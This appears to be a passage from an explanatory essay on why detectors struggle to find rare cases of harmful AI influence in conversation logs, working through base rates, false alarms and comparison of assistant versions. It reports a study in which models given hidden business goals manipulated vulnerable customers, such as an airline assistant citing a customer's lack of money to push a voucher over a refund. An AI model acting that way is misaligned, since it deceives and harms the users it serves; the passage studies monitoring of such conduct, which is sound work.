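Current detectors are far from accurate enough to find rare cases in conversation logs. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden business goals and recorded how the models treated customers who disclosed a vulnerability. In one case, an airline's assistant cited a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Detectors the researchers trained on such replies were 79% accurate when half the test cases were positive, while language models without this training averaged at most 62%. If the trained detectors were equally accurate on affected and unaffected conversations, and 1 in 1,000 conversations were affected, fewer than 4 in 1,000 alarms would be correct.

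*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found the same problem in an easier test, where the influence was obvious and the detector knew what to look for. For one kind of influence, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of cases but also flagged 24% of innocent answers. In the paper's example, checking 1,000 answers produces 5 correct alarms and 243 false ones. The paper gives the share of affected answers as 5%, but these counts fit 0.5%. At 5%, about 18% of alarms would be correct. When the detectors weren't told what kind of influence to look for, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of cases, and Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of innocent answers.

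False alarms also make the rates from the Claude logs uncertain. If the classifier wrongly rated just 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, that would account for about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier's ratings with human ratings and found that over 95% were within one level. But on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

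An investigator can raise the share of alarms that are correct by looking where influence is more common. If 8% of a group of conversations were affected, 62% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. This is a reason to check relationship advice before software questions, or a website with customer complaints before one chosen at random.

A detector that is nearly useless for judging single conversations can still help compare two versions of an assistant. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to the versions, and 1 in 1,000 conversations is affected with the first version and 2 in 1,000 with the second. The 95% accurate detector will flag 5.09% of conversations with the first and 5.18% with the second. The company would need nearly a million conversations per version to detect that difference reliably, and more if many came from the same users, but a large company has that many.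 It would also have to check that the detector's error rates are the same for both versions, because a new version that talked more about feelings might set off more false alarms.
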